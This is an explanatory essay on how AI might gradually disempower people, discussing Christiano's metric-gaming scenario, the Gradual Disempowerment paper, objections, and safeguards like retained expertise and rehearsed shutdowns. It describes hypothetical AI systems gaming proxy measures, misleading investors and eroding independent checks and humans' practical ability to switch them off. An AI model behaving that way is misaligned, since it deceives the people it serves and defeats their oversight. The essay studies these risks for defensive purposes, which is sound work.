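A police department shows how a measure can drift away from its purpose. If C is the number of burglaries and r is the share that victims report, the number of reports is

R = C × r.

If there are 1,000 burglaries and half are reported, the reported total is 500. Better patrols that prevent 100 burglaries would lower that total to 450. A longer reporting form that cuts the share reported to 40% would lower it to 400 without preventing any burglaries. An AI system that chose its methods by how much they lowered the reported total would choose the longer form over the patrols.

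Donald Hobson, who also commented on the post, thought people would quickly see through such a trick, because an AI system would have to try many bad methods before it found one that nobody noticed, and people would correct it each time. Christiano expects these corrections to work for a while. The department could survey households, discover that there were still 1,000 burglaries, and add the survey to its targets. Then anything that lowers the survey figure would also count as success, including wording that makes people less likely to mention a burglary. If AI also designs the survey, chooses whom to call and summarises the answers, the department would have no figure independent of the system it wants to check.

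In Christiano's projection, something like this happens in many institutions at once. Investors' AI advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect, and legislation seems to solve problems because people can no longer see the problems clearly. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for a time and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems serve the public worse than companies and corrupt officials did before. A country that slows down also falls behind its rivals.

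Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected people to avoid this by default. He pointed out that the argument seems to assume human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, when AI could improve that too. For example, an AI working for a newspaper could compare the police figures with insurance claims and hospital records. This is the third possibility from the start of the report, that AI makes institutions easier to understand. It is most convincing where people can confirm what the AI finds, as a reporter could by telephoning the people who made the insurance claims.

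Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought a society that had partly lost control would not stay that way. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media that manipulates people into clicking. If they had lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment. Using AI this way is most plausible if people can check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

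Shulman also assumes that the people able to reverse the harm would want to. A company that earns money from clicks may choose not to ask its AI how to stop manipulating users, even if the AI could explain exactly how. Still, he seems right that better AI gives reformers better tools, and Christiano says little about them in his post.

### The point at which recovery fails

In the second part of his post, Christiano described a point after which society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. He thought this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would put some AI systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, their failures would disrupt other systems, and frightened people would make mistakes. He connected this with a fear that some AI systems would seek power, but a society could be unable to recover even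 if none did. He thought that avoiding this point would take a large and perhaps very expensive effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes two ways systems can fail together. They may share a weakness, like the computers that all received CrowdStrike's faulty file, or one failure may cause the next, as in the Iberian blackout. Using several different AI models helps with a shared weakness, but stopping a chain of failures requires boundaries between systems, like the devices that cut the power lines between Spain and France.

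The researcher Richard Ngo found Christiano's account too vague to show which shocks society could recover from. He asked, for instance, whether AI would have to control the armed forces or only basic infrastructure, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. The objection is fair, but the blackout suggests a more definite version of the scenario, in which recovery fails because everything people would use for repairs depends on what has broken. Spain could restart its grid partly because France still had power to send. If every country's grid, telephones and repair crews relied on the same few AI models, a failure of those models might leave no country able to help the others.

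### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because they need people. People use some of their influence deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They have the rest because a society stops working if too many of its members are sick, untrained or unwilling to take part. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Both kinds weaken if AI takes over the work people now do.

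In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If companies stopped needing workers, people might still own shares or receive payments from the state, and might even be richer than today. But their spending would make up a shrinking share of demand, and AI would make more of the decisions about what to produce. In the worst case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy.

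Until recently, an idea survived only if people repeated it, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

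### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is clearest for the state, which needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army.

Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20 per cent from taxes on company profits. A general strike that cuts revenue from wages and spending by a tenth would cost it 8 per cent of its total revenue. If AI did most of the work and the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it 2 per cent. The government would also gain less from funding the schools and hospitals that keep people productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics, and can use the money to keep the elite and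 the army loyal.

Even a dictator needs officials to apply general rules to particular people, and those officials can delay or object. If AI did this work, elected ministers might still sign laws, but they would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing law meant. Citizens might need an AI to understand the rules they lived under.

Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats the families it recruits from risks a coup. Automated weapons would remove both limits, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it begins. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt such systems anyway, because their rivals will.

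The comparison with rentier states is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So people can keep political power when the state has little economic need of them, at least for several decades. But Norway still needs Norwegian officials and soldiers, and people still count the pensioners' votes and carry out the result. No existing country shows what happens when a state needs people for none of these things.

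### How the losses could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the state to protect them from the economy, or on public opinion to restrain the state, because influence can also run the other way. A company that replaces its staff with AI can use some of the extra profit to lobby for looser rules and advertise the benefits of automation. Looser rules then allow it to replace more staff, which pays for more lobbying. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both law and public attitudes.

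A remedy for one of these problems can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people don't starve, but they depend for their living on a government that depends less on them. If it regulates AI-made news to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they learn about the government. But giving citizens more direct control of the state also gives more power over the law to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

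These examples show that such loops are possible, but not that they are stronger than the forces working against them. Many governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes despite the lobbying, though this took decades and depended on doctors, officials and voters, whose influence AI might reduce.

### Slow adoption and continued control

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. They reject the forecast that AI will soon replace people widely, and expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of jobs consisting of supervising AI. They think a company that can't control its AI would find it too unreliable to be worth using.

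The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. American agencies have been slow to replace even their most critical old software, whereas in little more than a year Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it. An AI company is a poor guide to how quickly a tax office will change, so Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change.

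Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control is a more serious challenge, since people who seriously supervise AI still have influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode supervision, because a company that checks everything will lose business to one that doesn't. There was an early sign of this at the software company that doubled its output with AI, where people came to review a smaller share of the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability should hold for mistakes that cost the company money, but it applies less to mistakes that harm other people, such as a wrongly rejected benefit claim.

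### Leaving the problem to future AI

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people could keep their influence simply by asking AI how to do it, even if AI becomes as capable as these projections assume. First, people could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, because each owner pursues its own goal, such as profit or a military advantage. Second, they think nobody has a convincing picture of a society in which AI is highly capable and people still have real influence. Without one, people would struggle to say what they wanted from the AI or to recognise a good answer.

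Kulveit and colleagues want some help from AI, including AI delegates that could negotiate on a person's behalf and better forecasting tools. But waiting for AI to work out how to return power to citizens would be dangerous. An AI in 2040 might produce an excellent plan, but someone would still have to carry it out, and by then citizens might have little means of insisting on it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Governments could require human oversight, tax AI revenue or restrict what AI may own, but the more money such rules cost companies, the more reason companies have to evade them. A country that restricts AI on its own may also lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

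### Whether people could take the work back

It is easier to answer whether a particular organisation could take back the work it has given to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the right to reverse such a decision is not enough if people cannot do so in practice. For example, a ministry may have full legal authority over its AI and an engineer ready to switch it off, yet be unable to shut it down because pensions would stop.

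Dependence of this kind raises the amount of harm that a sensible manager will put up with. If a fault does harm H each week and will take w weeks to repair, it is worth switching the system off only if

H × w > S,

where S is the cost of doing without it for that time. Suppose repairs take ten weeks. An office that has kept enough trained staff can manage without its AI for $5 million, so it should switch off any fault that does more than $500,000 of harm a week. Ten years later the staff have gone and S is $200 million. The office should now keep the system running unless the fault does more than $20 million of harm a week, which is forty times as much. Its authority over the AI hasn't changed.

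Sienicki and Sienicki propose safeguards, including independent fallback systems, retained human expertise, and tested procedures for the changeover. The earlier cases provide some evidence for each.

- Fallback systems. Several of Spain's planned restarts failed, and the CrowdStrike outage cut some companies off from the recovery keys they needed for repairs. A fallback therefore has to work when the main system doesn't, and a second AI model with the same weaknesses may not.
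- Retained expertise. Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss of skill after losing their AI, but they had been examining patients themselves throughout, so the result says little about people who only watch a machine. The Fogbank engineers spent years recovering a skill that nobody had practised for a decade.
- Rehearsed withdrawal. Aircraft carrier crews train constantly and have few serious accidents, though no experiment shows that the training is the cause. The failed restarts in Spain are a reason to test a plan under realistic conditions before relying on it.

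All this evidence comes from single hospitals, companies or grids, which could get help from outside. Nobody has shown that a whole ministry could withdraw from AI, much less an economy. A benefits agency could test its own ability to do so fairly cheaply by switching off the AI in a few randomly chosen offices for a week each year, without warning. It would count how many urgent claims the staff settled and compare the result with other offices and earlier years. If the count fell from 80 per cent of the usual number to 40 per cent between tests, the agency would know that its staff were losing the ability to work without AI while it still had people who could train others. Some claimants would have to wait, so the agency would need a way to restore the AI quickly in emergencies.

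These safeguards protect people better against an AI breakdown than against a government that no longer needs its people. A ruler who prefers automated soldiers because they always obey has no wish to return to human soldiers, however many trained ones are available. To guard against this, courts and legislatures would have to limit what the state may automate while they can still enforce the limit.

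### Which premises are forecasts

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| Institutions pursue measures that miss part of what people want | Observed long before AI |
| AI makes this much worse | Forecast, disputed |
| People lose every independent way to check the measures | Forecast |
| States treat people better partly because they need them | Supported by history, with exceptions |
| AI replaces most people in the economy and the state | Forecast, though well advanced in some software companies |
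| A loss of influence in one domain causes losses in others | Observed where companies lobby; a forecast for AI |
| Society reaches a point where it can't recover from a shared failure | Forecast |

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends most on AI replacing people. If companies and governments still need large numbers of people in 2050, those people will still be able to withhold their work. Christiano's argument could hold even if everyone has a job, because people can be busy and well paid while relying on misleading figures.

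### The five questions

No one has ever understood a whole economy, but someone in most parts of it has known what they were doing and why. In the projected society, AI would write many of the laws and contracts, and there might be no one who fully understood even one of them. This would support the intensification view, but it is a forecast. It would not come true if governments adopted Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion to require laws that a person can understand.

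Recovering lost understanding would require people with the right training, who could become scarce early. Kulveit and colleagues point out that students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if AI can't yet do the work. A society could therefore run short of translators or junior lawyers because of a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Enrolment and hiring figures would show whether this was happening.

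An office that loses its AI can borrow staff from another. If every office lost its AI in the same week, none would have staff to spare, and training new staff takes months or years. How long people could manage without AI would depend on how much essential work they still did by hand and on their reserves, such as food in warehouses and cash in tills.

The need for people matters more here than in any of the earlier cases. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies are the right comparison for AI, but those systems have always run on people who could refuse to take part. AI still needs people to build data centres, make chips and keep the power on, which gives considerable leverage to a few skilled groups but little to a redundant clerk. The intensification view is strongest if even those jobs disappear, but that part of the projection has the least support from present evidence.

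Institutions would probably fail together more often than they do today, since a few companies supply the leading models and many institutions would use the same ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower kind of shared failure, in which people lose influence over the economy, then the state, and then what they hear about both. A crash like the CrowdStrike outage is obvious on the day it happens, but a loss of influence spread over thirty years might never be obvious enough on any one day for anyone to call for repairs.
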